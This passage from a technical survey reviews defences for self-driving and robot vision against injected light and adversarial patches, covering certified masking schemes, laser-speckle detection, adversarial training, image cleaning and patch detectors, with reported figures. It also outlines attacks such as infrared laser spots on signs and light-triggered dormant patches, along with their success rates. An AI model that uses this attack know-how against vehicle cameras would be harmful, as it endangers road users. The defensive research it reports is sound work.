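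An outsider could fit an approximate φ to recordings of attacked frames, but the proof would then need a limit on its largest error. Li and colleagues can calculate such a limit for rotation because they know the rule that causes the error. With a secret ISP, the outsider has only measurements, and the error could be larger in a frame that nobody recorded. The learned perturbation sets of Wong and Kolter have the same problem.

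An L2 certificate needs no model of the ISP, because it covers every finished picture within its radius. The manufacturer knows the processing, so it could in principle write down φ and try to prove robustness over the light's parameters. It would need a new proof whenever a software update changed the processing.

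## Certified defences against patches

A small-distance certificate doesn't cover the five-row band of light because the band changes pixel values too much. Certificates against patches assume limits only on the size and shape of the region that the attacker changes. Whether they cover injected light therefore depends much more on which pixels the light changes than on how strongly it changes them.

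### Voting over strips

One way to get such a certificate is to show the classifier only a small part of the picture at a time, so that a patch can affect only some of its answers. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, did this with narrow strips. The classifier labels each strip with the rest of the picture blanked out, and the most common label becomes the final answer.

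If a strip starts at every column and those near the edge wrap round to the other side, a picture w pixels wide has w strips. *Filtered-ViT* (2025), which describes a later patch defence, gives the share of strips that a patch can touch as

(m + s − 1) / w

where m is the width of the patch and s the width of a strip. With a 32-pixel patch, 25-pixel strips and a 224-pixel picture, the patch touches 56 strips, a quarter of the total. At worst, each of those strips switches its vote from the right label to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by two. The right label therefore wins against every possible patch if it leads by more than 112 votes in the clean picture. A result of 170 votes to 40 is safe, but 140 to 50 is not.

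But a 25-pixel strip shows very little of most objects. In a comparison by Xiang and colleagues, strip voting labelled only 44.4% of clean ImageNet pictures correctly, certified 14.0% of them against a square patch covering 2% of the picture, and took 4.7 seconds per picture. Later researchers replaced the classifier with a vision transformer, a network that divides the picture into small tiles and compares them with one another. According to *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023), this version needs less computation and loses much less accuracy on clean pictures.

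### Double masking

PatchCleanser masks a small part of the image and runs the classifier on the rest. If the mask covers the whole patch, the classifier receives only unaltered pixels.

The defender doesn't know where the patch is, so the masks have to allow for every position. Xiang and colleagues require a covering set, which means that for every patch the attacker may use, at least one mask hides all of it. Masks of 32 by 32 pixels in every possible position would cover every patch of that size, but a 224-by-224 picture has 37,249 such positions. PatchCleanser instead uses larger masks that overlap:

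s = ⌈(n − p + 1) / k⌉ and m = p + s − 1

Here n is the width of the picture, p is the width of the patch, k is the number of mask positions in each direction, s is the step from one mask to the next, and m is the width of a mask. The brackets mean rounding up. For n = 224, p = 32 and k = 6, the step is 33 pixels and the masks are 64 pixels wide. With pixel columns numbered from 0, the first mask hides columns 0 to 63 and the second hides columns 33 to 96. A patch that starts at column 32 fits under the first mask, and one that starts at column 33 fits under the second. Six positions across and six down give 36 masks, each hiding about 8% of the picture.

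The defence then classifies a picture in up to three steps:

1. It makes 36 copies of the picture, puts a different mask on each, and classifies them all. If the 36 labels agree, it returns that label.
2. If they don't, it takes each copy whose label differs from the majority and adds all 36 masks to it in turn, as a second mask. If the copy keeps its label under every second mask, the defence returns that label.
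3. If no minority copy passes this test, the defence returns the majority label.

Suppose a patch on a stop sign causes 33 of the 36 masked copies to be labelled "speed limit" and two to be labelled "yield". The remaining copy, whose mask hides the patch, is labelled "stop". In the second step, the "stop" copy keeps its label under a second mask because the patch is already hidden. The "yield" copies still show part of the patch, and their label changes to "stop" when a second mask hides it, so the defence rejects them. It returns "stop", although only one of the 36 copies had that label.

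### Why unanimous correct labels prove robustness

This works only if the classifier can read the sign with two masks on it. Let F be the classifier, M the set of masks, and x ⊙ m the picture x with mask m on it. For a clean picture x with the true label y, the condition is

F(x ⊙ m₀ ⊙ m₁) = y for every m₀ and m₁ in M

The two masks may be the same one, so the classifier must also be right under every single mask. Now suppose the attacker adds a patch. Some mask m* hides all of it, and under m* the attacked picture is identical to the clean one. Xiang and colleagues prove that the defence cannot then return a wrong label at any of the three steps:

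- If all 36 labels agree, they must be right, because the copy under m* has the right label.
- If a minority copy has a wrong label, m* is among its second masks. It hides the patch and changes the label to the right one, so the defence rejects the copy.
- If the majority label is wrong, the copy under m* is in the minority. No second mask can change its label, so the defence returns it and never gets as far as the majority label.

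The defender certifies a test picture only if the classifier labels it correctly under every combination of one or two masks, 666 in all.

### Certified accuracy since 2022

PatchCleanser works with any classifier, so it can use the most accurate one available. In 2022, with a vision transformer, it reached a certified accuracy of 62.1% on ImageNet against a square patch covering 2% of the image. The best earlier method in the comparison reached 26.0%. Accuracy on clean images was 83.9%, less than one percentage point lower than with the same network without the defence.

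The defence took about 0.67 seconds per picture on one graphics processor. Using fewer and larger masks cut this to 0.08 seconds, but certified accuracy fell to 44.3%. A system can instead treat disagreement between masked copies as an alarm. This gives a weaker guarantee that is easier to prove, and Xiang and colleagues certified up to 74.3% of pictures for it. But an attacker can set off the alarm at will, which is a problem for a car with no driver to take over.

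Many certification failures come from the masks. If two masks hide the whole object, no classifier can be expected to identify it. In other cases enough of the object remains visible, but the classifier has had too little training on images masked that way. Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches*, trained classifiers on the masked copies of each image that produced the largest errors, whereas PatchCleanser's training had used randomly placed masks. Against a patch covering 3% of the image, certified accuracy rose from 58.1% to 62.3%.

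In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) report 75.5% for a 2% patch with only one round of masking. They place the masks so that several of them, six in the main tests, each hide any given patch. If the masked copies of the image get different labels and one label appears exactly six times, the defence returns that label. Otherwise it returns the majority label.

This figure is hard to accept as a certified accuracy. Certification would need a proof that the voting rule always finds the right label, but the paper's four theorems establish only when a mask covers a patch and how many masks are necessary. Suppose there are 20 masks, and the six that hide the patch give "stop". If six of the other copies give "yield" and eight give "speed limit", "stop" and "yield" both appear exactly six times and the rule can't choose between them. If instead one of the other copies gives "stop" and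 the remaining 13 give "speed limit", "stop" appears seven times and the rule returns "speed limit". Patches that produce these splits may be hard to make, but a certificate has to rule them out. Xiang and colleagues added their second round because one round cannot reliably separate the genuine labels from those the attacker controls.

The saving in computation is also doubtful. Lyu and colleagues' formula gives 1,176 masks in this test, while PatchCleanser needs 36 masks for most clean pictures and 666 mask combinations to certify a picture.

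MRCert, the 2026 method that can certify pictures already under attack, has a lower certified accuracy because its conditions are stricter. If a picture appears clean, its label must stay the same under every combination of up to three masks. If a picture appears patched, at least one mask must produce a label that stays the same under any three further masks. With a 32-pixel patch, Zhou and colleagues certified 39.5% of clean ImageNet pictures. They then attacked 500 pictures with real patches of that size and certified 24.8% of the results. For 15.6% of clean pictures, they could prove in advance that the picture and every patched version of it would get a certificate. Certifying the 50,000 pictures in ImageNet's validation set took 34 hours on one graphics processor, or about 2.4 seconds each.

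The table gives results on ImageNet for a patch of about 32 by 32 pixels. The figures for strip voting with a vision transformer come from a comparison by Zhou and colleagues.

| Defence | Correct on clean pictures | Reported certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Strip voting, 2020 | 44.4% | 14.0% |
| Strip voting with a vision transformer, 2022 | 69.3% | 38.3% |
| PatchCleanser, 2022 | 83.9% | 62.1% |
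| CertMask, 2025 (no proof for the voting rule) | 84.5% | 75.5% |
| MRCert, 2026 | 81.3% | 39.5% |

### Masks for a band of light

The masks in the example above, sized for a 32-by-32 patch, are 64 pixels wide. The five-row band is 224 pixels wide, so at least 160 of its columns stay visible in every copy with one mask. The masks are therefore not a covering set for this attack, and the proof no longer guarantees a correct result: the classifier could give all 36 copies the same wrong label.

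However, the proof does not require square masks. The formula for the step and the mask size also works for full-width masks that move down the picture. For a five-row band and a limit of 36 masks, it gives a step of seven rows and a mask height of 11 rows, and 32 masks are enough. Each hides about 5% of the picture, less than the square masks hide.

Xiang and colleagues have in effect already tested such masks, though not with light in mind. Their attacker could use any rectangle covering up to 1% of the picture, from long thin ones to squares. To cover all of these, they built masks for six shapes, one of which is five rows high and 224 pixels wide. That attacker could fill only two full rows, but the masks cover any band of up to five, so the certificates also hold for the band in the example. On a random sample of 500 ImageNet pictures, certified accuracy was 49.8%, compared with 68.2%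 for 1% squares alone. Masks for bands only would probably do better than 49.8%, since they wouldn't have to cover the other five shapes.

Strip voting can also protect against a band if the strips run parallel to it. If the strips are horizontal and 25 rows high, a five-row horizontal band touches only 29 of the 224, compared with 56 for the square patch, so a lead of more than 58 votes is enough to guarantee the prediction. Vertical strips give no guarantee, because a horizontal band crosses all of them. The low accuracy of strip voting remains a problem.

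A real attack with flickering light may put several bands in one frame. PatchCleanser can handle two patches by treating every pair of masks as a single mask, so that at least one pair hides both. The classifier must then be right under every combination of up to four masks. For two square patches of 1% each, Xiang and colleagues certified 45.8% of a sample of 500 pictures, compared with 63.2% for one patch of 2%. With the 32 masks for bands, there are 528 combinations to check for one band and 41,448 for two. Four of those masks can also hide up to a fifth of the picture.

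Tall bands, such as those that form at night, are even harder to defend against because the masks must be at least as tall as the band, so they hide more of the scene. For square patches, PatchCleanser's certified accuracy falls to 46.1% at 64 by 64 pixels and 20.5% at 112 by 112. A band with the same area as the larger square is 56 rows high, a quarter of the picture. Certified accuracy for the band may differ, but the figures for squares show roughly how quickly the guarantee weakens.

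Masks also can't remove the changes that flare and automatic exposure make outside the band. To cover those changes, a certified defence would have to combine the masks with a proof that small changes in the rest of the image don't alter the classifier's output.

### Robots that act on masked images

Lu and colleagues adapted double masking to robots in CertVLA, published in August 2026. A classifier can give two masked images the same label, but a robot's movement is a list of numbers, and two masked images hardly ever produce exactly the same list. The team therefore measured how much each pair of masks changes the movement when there is no attack, and set a tolerance that at least half of clean runs should stay within from start to finish.

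At each decision, the defence looks for a mask under which the planned movement stays within the tolerance no matter which second mask the defence adds. The robot then carries out the movement planned with the first mask alone. If no mask passes this test, the robot uses the best candidate, and the run loses its certificate.

The team tested four robot models in simulation on tasks such as moving objects to a goal. Each range in the table runs from the lowest to the highest model average over four groups of tasks.

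| Attack in simulation | Runs that succeeded | Runs that succeeded with a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 84–94% | 62–94% |
| Altered object texture | 70–95% | 56–89% |

Some individual results were weaker than the averages. In the longest tasks, two of the models succeeded in only 37% and 40% of runs with altered textures. In the ten trials with the real robot arm, both rates were below every average in the table.

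The guarantee doesn't depend on what caused the change, so it would also apply to a small spot of light in the robot's camera. It doesn't cover a full-width band, because the masks are square. A different mask shape could solve that, as it does for PatchCleanser, but the robot would still have to rely on the rest of the view.

### Infrared light on traffic signs

The tests above use photographs of animals and everyday objects, or a robot's workspace. Traffic signs are harder to defend, because a sign's whole meaning can depend on a few strokes of paint. In *Invisible Reflections*, Takami Sato and colleagues tested PatchCleanser on signs attacked with light.

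The attack shines an infrared laser onto the sign, which leaves a coloured spot in images from cameras without an infrared filter. The team tested it on four such cameras. Indoors, the attack succeeded up to 100% of the time. Outdoors, with a car moving at up to 13 kilometres per hour, sign classifiers were wrong in at least 80.5% of frames. In stationary outdoor tests, the spot covered 7% to 17% of the sign.

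A patch defence seems ideal for a compact spot. To test this, the team simulated spots about 10 pixels across on small images of stop signs and speed-limit signs. They ran PatchCleanser with masks for a 9-pixel patch (about 2% of the image) and then a 12-pixel patch (about 4%). The table gives averages over four combinations of sign and classifier.

| Result | Clean signs, 2% patch | Attacked signs, 2% patch | Clean signs, 4% patch | Attacked signs, 4% patch |
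|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without the defence | 95% | 29% | 95% | 29% |
| Correct with the defence | 82% | 4% | 66% | 4% |
| Masked copies all agree on the right label | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Masked copies all agree on a wrong label | 13% | 54% | 29% | 71% |

The defence worsened the results in every column. The team call the cases in the last row "mis-certified" and report an average of 33.5% across clean and attacked signs for the smaller masks and 50% for the larger ones.

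The masks must be responsible for the failures on clean signs, since no laser was used on them. The classifiers read 95% of those signs correctly without masks, and the share of unanimous wrong answers more than doubled when the masks became larger. If a mask hides the left side of the 3 on a sign for 35 miles per hour, the sign can look like one for 85. In one of the team's examples, all 36 masked versions of a stop sign were classified as "yield". In another, every masked version of a speed-limit sign was classified as a limit of 55 for trucks. The team suspects that people would struggle with some of these images too. PatchCleanser relies on the classifier giving the same right answer when part of the picture is missing, which is reasonable for pictures of dogs but much less so for signs with numbers. Xiang and colleagues had warned that masks can change an image's meaning in some tasks.

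Training the classifiers on masked pictures first, as Xiang and colleagues normally do, might remove some of the failures. The sign test used the same classifiers as the attack tests, apparently without this training. However, training can't restore a hidden digit. The samples were also small, as the percentages for individual classifiers on clean signs are all consistent with a set of 14 images.

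Together, the light spot and the masks could cause far more errors than either did alone. One classifier read every attacked stop sign correctly without the defence, because the team had limited the size of the spot. With the smaller masks, it read 93% of clean stop signs correctly but none of the attacked ones, and for 90% of the attacked signs the masked copies agreed on a wrong label.

### Does "mis-certified" contradict the proof?

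These results are consistent with PatchCleanser's theorem, which covers an image only if every masked prediction matches the true label. Checking this requires a labelled image. If a stop sign's masked copies are all classified as "yield", the sign gets no certificate, even though the predictions agree. With the masks for a 4% patch, no clean sign passed this check, so the theorem does not cover any of them.

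With the smaller masks, the classifier passed the comparison for 64% of clean stop signs but failed on every attacked one. These results are consistent because the masks were made for a patch at most 9 pixels across, and the spot was about 10 pixels across. A spot of that size can fall between two masks so that neither hides all of it.

A car on the road has no true label to compare with, so it can only check whether the masked copies agree. The results rule out relying on that check, because agreement was a poor guide to the correct label on these signs. Even on clean signs, with the smaller masks, the copies agreed on a wrong label almost as often as on the right one.

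Invisible light also makes it harder to choose the size of the masks. A sticker that covers most of a sign would attract attention, so a defender can assume some limit on its size. *Invisible Reflections* points out that an attacker can enlarge an infrared spot without making it any more visible to people. A defender could use larger masks, but the table shows their drawbacks for signs.

### Detecting laser speckle

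Sato and colleagues propose detecting the laser itself. When laser light bounces off a rough surface, the reflected waves interfere and produce speckle, a random grain of bright and dark dots. In the camera's image, infrared speckle also has a single false colour, such as purple or orange, which depends on the sensor and the surrounding light.

The detector first picks out the parts of the sign that have one of these colours. It then filters out smooth areas and keeps fine detail, where brightness changes sharply from one pixel to the next. If such detail fills more than 1% of the selected area, the detector reports an attack. The test doesn't depend on the size or shape of the spot, so it avoids the main difficulty with masks.

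The team tested the detector on real images from one of their cameras, using 75 attacked and 75 clean images taken by day and the same numbers at night. By day it caught 96% of attacks and raised false alarms on 2.7% of clean images. At night it caught 92% and raised false alarms on 6.7%.

Those false-alarm rates are too high for a car to react to every alarm. If a car films a clean sign in 20 frames and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 42% by day and 75% at night. The car would have to wait for several alarms in a row, or combine the alarms with other evidence.

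The detector is an empirical defence, and it was tested under favourable conditions. The team had measured the false colours beforehand, and the attacks were not designed to avoid detection. The detector also works only for laser light reflected from a rough surface, so the results give little evidence about other infrared sources or light sent straight into the lens. An infrared filter would stop this attack, but it would make the car's vision worse in the dark.

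## Adversarial training, input cleaning and patch detection

Most published defences for machine vision are empirical, meaning they are supported by test results but not by proof. Chattopadhyay and colleagues conclude from their survey that a defence often resists only particular types of attack, and that none resists them all. Light attacks on the camera also change the image in ways that few designers of these defences considered.

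### Training against the worst case

In adversarial training, the trainer attacks each training image, using the model's current parameters, and then adjusts the parameters so that the model labels the attacked image correctly. In symbols, the trainer looks for

min over θ of E[ max over x′ in B(x) of ℓ(f_θ(x′), y) ]

Here θ denotes the model's parameters, E is the average over the labelled training images, and ℓ is the loss, which grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker picks the image in the perturbation set B(x) that gives the highest loss (the inner maximum), and the trainer picks the parameters that keep this worst-case loss small on average (the outer minimum).

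Nobody can calculate the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so researchers approximate it with a few steps of projected gradient descent. With ten steps, each image takes roughly eleven rounds of computation instead of one.

The formula contains only images in B(x), so the training doesn't reward resistance to any other change. Suppose a very simple model multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "stop" if the total is above zero. If the sizes of the weights add up to 30, an attacker who can change every value by 4/255 can lower the total by at most 30 × 4/255, or about 0.47. A sign with a total of 0.6 is safe from that attacker. But suppose a band of light raises the values in a few rows by 0.3, and the weights on those rows are all negative, with sizes that add up to 3. The total falls by 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, and the model no longer outputs "stop". Training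 against the small changes keeps the overall weight down, but it doesn't prevent a few rows from carrying a tenth of it.

### Unforeseen changes

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, tested adversarially trained models on attacks they were not trained on. In one comparison, a model trained against small L2 changes had an accuracy of 84.0% under an L2 attack, but 7.6% under an L-infinity attack and 5.3% under an attack that bends the picture slightly.

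Part of the drop is due to the size of the changes. The team trained with L2 limits of 1 or less, but their L-infinity limit of 8 steps out of 255 allows an L2 distance of up to about 12 in a 224-by-224 colour image. Bending can also produce a large L2 distance, because moving a sharp edge by one pixel completely changes the values along it. The five-row band of light is also large, with an L2 size of about 10.

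Dai and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse a model can do under one attack than under another. Apart from a sampling error, the gap in average loss is at most a constant times the sum of the largest shifts the two attacks can cause in the model's raw scores. They therefore added a penalty on such shifts to the training. Across L2 changes, bending and recolouring, this raised accuracy under the worst attack for each image by about 5.5%. But the trainer can measure the shift only for attacks already known, so the theorem gives little assurance about a new one.

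A manufacturer could also retrain its model whenever someone publishes a new attack. Dai and colleagues retrained for 10 passes through the training data, compared with 100 for the original training. They found that retraining on a new attack can make a model less resistant to old ones, although a penalty they added to the training reduced this effect. They did not test injected light.

### Training on simulated light

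The obvious way to prepare a model for light attacks is to include examples of them in its training images. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025), a study of attacks that imitate natural damage, notes that when earlier studies of laser, shadow and neon attacks tested defences, they mainly used adversarial training.

High accuracy on prepared images can be weak evidence that a defence works, as two papers show. *Adversarial Catoptric Light* (2022) describes an attack with coloured reflected light, and *Adversarial Neon Beam* (2022) describes one with glowing beams. For each attack, researchers added 27 colours of simulated light to 50,000 ImageNet pictures and trained a network on the resulting 1.35 million images. The retrained networks mostly labelled over 90% of such images correctly. But an ordinary network of this type labels only about 80% of clean ImageNet pictures correctly, so the tests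 probably included pictures used in training.

The researchers then ran their attacks again on the retrained networks. The success rate fell from 87.9% to 69.4% for reflected light and from 84.4% to 70.7% for neon beams. The attacks also needed about three times as many queries with reflected light and about twice as many with neon beams. The gain was probably modest because the attack searches for the light settings that the network handles worst, whereas the training images used settings chosen in advance, which in effect replaced the inner maximum in the formula with a fixed sample.

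Adversarial training had similar results in other tests with light. Even after such training, the near-infrared patterns of Zimmer et al. worked more than half the time. He et al. used adversarial training to protect depth software against their scratched lens covers, then defeated the retrained software by optimising the scratch against it.

The published test closest to a band of light uses strips of false colour, which appear when electromagnetic interference destroys rows of image data. In *A Simulation Framework for Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2024), researchers retrained three object detectors on about 700 everyday photographs with simulated strips and tested them on about 300 others. They also retrained each detector on the same photographs without strips, to check whether extra training alone helped. The table gives mean average precision at an overlap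 of 0.5.

| Detector | Clean images, original model | Strips, original model | Strips, retrained on clean images | Strips, retrained on strips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| YOLOX | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.34 |

DETR recovered about two fifths of what it had lost, and the other two recovered less. For Faster R-CNN, more than half of the small gain came from training on clean images. The strips were in random positions in both training and testing, so the results don't cover an attacker who chooses the most damaging positions. The study also gives no scores for clean images after retraining, so it is unknown whether the defence makes detection worse on them. Guo and colleagues expected adversarial training against their flickering lamps to need a great deal of data and possibly to make sign recognition worse when there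 is no attack.

In the strip study, a simulated image took half a second to produce and a real one about a minute and a half. But a model can learn features of the simulation that real attacks lack. In a later study of GhostStripe, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to recognise signs with coloured stripes. It detected every attack in the simulated test images, but only 73.8% in images from their road tests. A hand-written rule based on the edges between stripes detected 95.9% of the real attacks, with false alarms on 1.5% of clean signs.

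### Cleaning the image

Input cleaning alters the image before it reaches the model and leaves the model itself unchanged. The simplest methods remove fine detail, where small adversarial changes often lie. JPEG compression, for instance, describes each small block of the picture as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns and stores the fine ones less precisely. Smoothing replaces each pixel with the average or median of its neighbours.

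Smoothing works well when the changes alternate between brighter and darker. In the example from the first section, an attacker changed four grey pixels from 100, 120, 140 and 160 to 104, 116, 144 and 156. Averaging in pairs removes this attack completely, because the first pair averages 110 and the second 150 both before and after the change.

A band of light raises all the pixel values in an area together, so averaging inside the band does not remove it. A median filter, which takes the middle value of a group of neighbouring pixels, can remove a band if most of the group lies outside it. For a band five rows high, the group must span at least 11 rows, and taller bands need larger groups. A distant traffic sign may be only 20 or 30 rows high in the image, and an 11-row filter would wipe out most of its lettering.

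Generative purification uses a model of what natural images look like to remove an attacker's changes. In one common version, the defence adds random noise to hide the changes, and a diffusion model then removes the noise. A little noise hides a faint pattern, but a bright band needs so much more that the noise also hides parts of the real scene, which the diffusion model then has to invent. The model also has to invent the parts of the scene where the light has saturated the sensor.

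He and colleagues tested two kinds of cleaning against the streaks from a scratched cover. Flare-removal software reduced the error in estimated distance but risked removing real parts of the scene. General image enhancement, which a driving system might use anyway, left some of the error and could even increase it. They conclude that a defence probably has to inspect the optics.

Cleaning works better when its designers know exactly what to remove. Guo and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator to turn striped signs into clean ones. They tested it on real road images that the classifier had misclassified because of the stripes. After cleaning, the classifier identified 70.8% of these signs correctly. The generator slightly changed the tint of clean signs, but the classifier still identified all of them correctly. This is one of the better results for a defence against light, at least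 on clean images, but it depends on the sign still being partly legible under the stripes and on the attack being the one the generator was trained for.

### Finding and removing a patch

A patch defence usually tries to locate the suspicious region and black it out before the object detector runs. Some train a network to recognise patches from examples. Others look for properties common in patches, such as abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, or compare each region with a generative model's prediction.

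Researchers had tested these defences on different patches with different settings, so the results were hard to compare. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested 11 of them under the same conditions in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*. They used 13 attacks and 11 object detectors to make 94 types of patch, which they added to photographs to produce 94,000 images. The table shows how well the detectors found people in the main digital test with each of six of the nine empirical defences. Average precision runs from 0 to 100, and the last column gives the worst result for any combination of patch and detector.

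| Defence | Method | Mean average precision for people | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30.7 | Not reported |
| NutNet | Generative model | 76.5 | 55.8 |
| PAD | Marks out regions that don't fit the scene | 76.1 | 41.0 |
| NAPGuard | Network trained to detect patches | 75.9 | 46.9 |
| LGS | Smooths areas with abrupt changes | 71.6 | 29.6 |
| SAC | Network trained to outline patches | 60.9 | 20.6 |
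| DIFFender | Diffusion model | 56.2 | 12.0 |

The top three perform almost equally on average but differ more in the worst case. PAD also takes about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for a car. Accuracy in finding patches was a poor predictor of protection. NAPGuard located patches best, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet, which was only average at locating them.

The team then printed 30 of the patches and photographed them with a phone at different distances, angles and light levels. Defences that had done well in the digital test mostly did well again, but PAD, which someone could easily have picked from the digital scores alone, fell behind many of the others. It still found and removed the patches, but often mistook people for patches and removed them too.

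In a further test where the attacker knew the defence, SAC was easy to bypass. LGS relies on abrupt changes, so a smoother patch got past it. PAD held up well, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to its complex segmentation model, which makes it hard to calculate how to improve the patch.

That explanation is a reason for caution. Defensive distillation, an early defence that Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe, cut the success of one attack from 95% to less than 0.5%. It did this by making the signals that attackers use to improve an image 10³⁰ times smaller. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner soon defeated the defence with attacks that got round this obstacle. PAD may be sturdier, but a failed search for a better patch doesn't show that none exists.

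Most of the defences also barely improved detection against patches that look natural, such as a picture of a dog, though these patches did less damage to begin with. The usual explanation was that natural-looking patches contain less fine detail. Zheng and colleagues found little difference, and concluded that the defences failed because such patches differ from the ones the defences' designers had used.

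The team found support for this when it retrained three of the defences on its varied collection and tested them on two kinds of patch that it had left out. On one of these, retraining raised average precision from 4.2 to 71.3 with SAC, but only from 18.3 to 22.4 with another defence, Adyolo. Variety in the training data clearly helps, but it is hard to predict how much.

In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) tested a harder case, in which a detector is trained on one patch design and then has to recognise nine others. It only has to decide whether an image contains a patch. On the design used in training, the best detector was right about 99% of the time. On unseen designs, the best accuracy was 79.9% on one set of photographs and 76.9% on the other, and random noise in the images lowered it by another 5 or 6 percentage points. The detector that did best on familiar patches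 did badly on unfamiliar ones. Kumar and Agarwal warn that near-perfect scores on familiar patches can give a false sense of security.

They also found that noise makes the patches themselves more effective. One widely used classifier gave the attacker's chosen label for 7% of patched images, and for about 28% to 30% when the images were also noisy. Cameras produce more noise in the dark, so tests on clean daytime photographs may understate the risk at night.

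A band of light differs more from the patches that detectors are usually trained on than one printed design differs from another. It has no left or right edge to detect, and it may be smooth and almost transparent. A patch detector can't be assumed to recognise it without new training and tests.

### A patch that light switches on

An ordinary printed patch affects every car that passes, so someone may notice it before the intended victim arrives. *L-HAWK* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, NDSS 2025) describes a patch that stays harmless until laser light reaches the camera, where the rolling shutter turns the light into a coloured stripe in the image. The team designed the patch and stripe together so that the model makes the intended mistake when both are present but behaves normally with the patch alone.

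A stripe of injected light has few adjustable features, so on its own it is poorly suited to making a model detect a particular object. Combining it with a patch helps because the patch supplies the fine detail, while the attacker uses the light to select which car is affected. But the attacker has to put up the patch, keep the light on the camera, and know the car's camera model. In the main tests, the attacker also knew the detection model.

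The first tests used four stationary cameras and three object detectors. With the light on, the attack hid an object in 99.6% of frames on average, changed an object's label in 84.4% and made a false object appear in 79.0%. The paper's own averages are higher, at 99.8%, 90.3% and 88.4%, because they include tests with the light off, where success meant the patch had no effect. All these figures come from the best 150 consecutive frames in a video of about 300.

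The headline success rate of 91.9% was measured with the attacker 50 metres from a slowly moving car and the patch never more than 15 metres from the car. It covers hiding objects and creating false ones, but not changing labels, and counts only the best 50 consecutive frames. Against detectors the patches were not designed for, hiding an object still worked in about 90% of those frames, but creating one worked in only about 27%.

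At higher speeds, the team counted all the usable frames. At 50 kilometres per hour, the attack hid an object in 84% of frames, created one in 52% and changed a label in 32%. The rates were lower than at 10 kilometres per hour because the light missed the camera more often. A person was driving, so these tests show how the attack changed the detectors' output, not how a self-driving car would have reacted. The attack also worked more than 80% of the time on a small robot programmed to halt at stop signs.

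Liu and colleagues then tested adversarial training and an input transformation, a form of input cleaning. The last column shows the detector's mean average precision on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Detector precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4% | 45.4 |
| Adversarial training | 41.6% | 34.5 |
| Input transformation | 68.6% | 28.8 |

Adversarial training more than halved the success rate, to 41.6%, but the detector lost about a quarter of its precision. With the transformation, the detector lost more than a third of its precision and over two thirds of attacks still succeeded. The team consider both defences suitable only where high performance isn't needed, which makes them a poor fit for cars. They report no attempt to redesign the patch against the retrained detector. Given the results with neon beams and reflected light, 41.6% is best read as the success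 rate of an attacker who hasn't yet adapted.

The patch defences did far better. SentiNet looks for a region that controls the model's answer and checks whether it has the same effect in other pictures. PatchGuard limits how much any small region can contribute to the answer, and PatchCleanser compares the model's answers when different parts of the image are masked. With the light on, SentiNet flagged 99.4% of patches, PatchGuard 100% and PatchCleanser 99.0%. With the light off, the rates were 2.5%, 4.7% and 3.8%.

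The low figures make sense because all three methods depend on the patch's influence on the model, and a dormant patch has almost none. Missing a dormant patch does no immediate harm to the car, but other cars will drive past without reporting it, and the targeted car gets no warning until the attack has begun. The team add that these methods need too much computation for many real-time systems.

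The high figures are good evidence that a car could notice this attack, provided it can run the checks fast enough. They don't show that the car would then identify the object correctly, since Zheng and colleagues found in their benchmark that a defence can locate patches well without protecting the detector well. PatchCleanser's proof doesn't guarantee correct identification either, because a mask that hides the patch leaves most of the stripe visible. The paper also doesn't report any tests in which the attacker designs the patch and the light to avoid these defences. Zheng and colleagues designed attacks to avoid other defences, with some success.

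Above all, Liu and colleagues tested only attacks that included a compact printed patch that the defences could find, not light alone. The bands that Köhler and colleagues produced hide objects without a patch and can cross the whole picture, so there may be no small region that determines the model's output. A 99% detection rate for L-HAWK is therefore no reason to expect a similar rate for bands. Against their own attack, Liu and colleagues recommend changing the order in which the camera exposes its rows, which would break up the stripe before the image reaches any model.

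## Detecting injected light and redesigning the camera

Liu and colleagues recommend changing the row order, a defence that, unlike most discussed so far, is based on how the sensor records light. A defender can use knowledge of the sensor in software to recognise the traces that injected light leaves, or in hardware to stop those traces from forming.

### Comparing each frame with the one before

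Injected light often appears suddenly, so one simple check is to measure how much each frame differs from the last. Köhler and colleagues tried this on ten pairs of consecutive frames from each of 100 driving videos. They left the earlier frame of each pair clean and added simulated blinding or bands to the later one. A program then scored the change with three common measures of image similarity and reported an attack if the score passed a threshold.

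If ordinary traffic produces scores of up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, the threshold has to be above 0.4 to avoid false alarms. A blinded frame might score 0.9 and set off the alarm, while a frame with a few thin bands might score 0.2 and pass as normal. In the real results, with no false alarms, the check caught every blinding attack but only 6.55% of band attacks, even in the setting worst for the attacker.

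A different threshold would not have helped much in detecting bands. When the team compared a random attacked pair with a random normal pair, a pair with bands had the higher score only 61% to 81% of the time in the two settings they describe, and guessing would give 50%. A blinded pair had the higher score at least 99% of the time. The absence of false alarms also means little, because the test used at most 1,000 pairs, and a camera that films 30 frames a second records that many in about half a minute.

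Another check compares the model's answers instead of the pictures. In *Invisible Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured how much a sign classifier's results varied over a short run of frames by calculating their entropy. The entropy is 0 if the classifier outputs "stop" for ten frames in a row, and 1 bit if it outputs "stop" for five and "yield" for five. A high value is suspicious because a real sign doesn't change its meaning as the car approaches.

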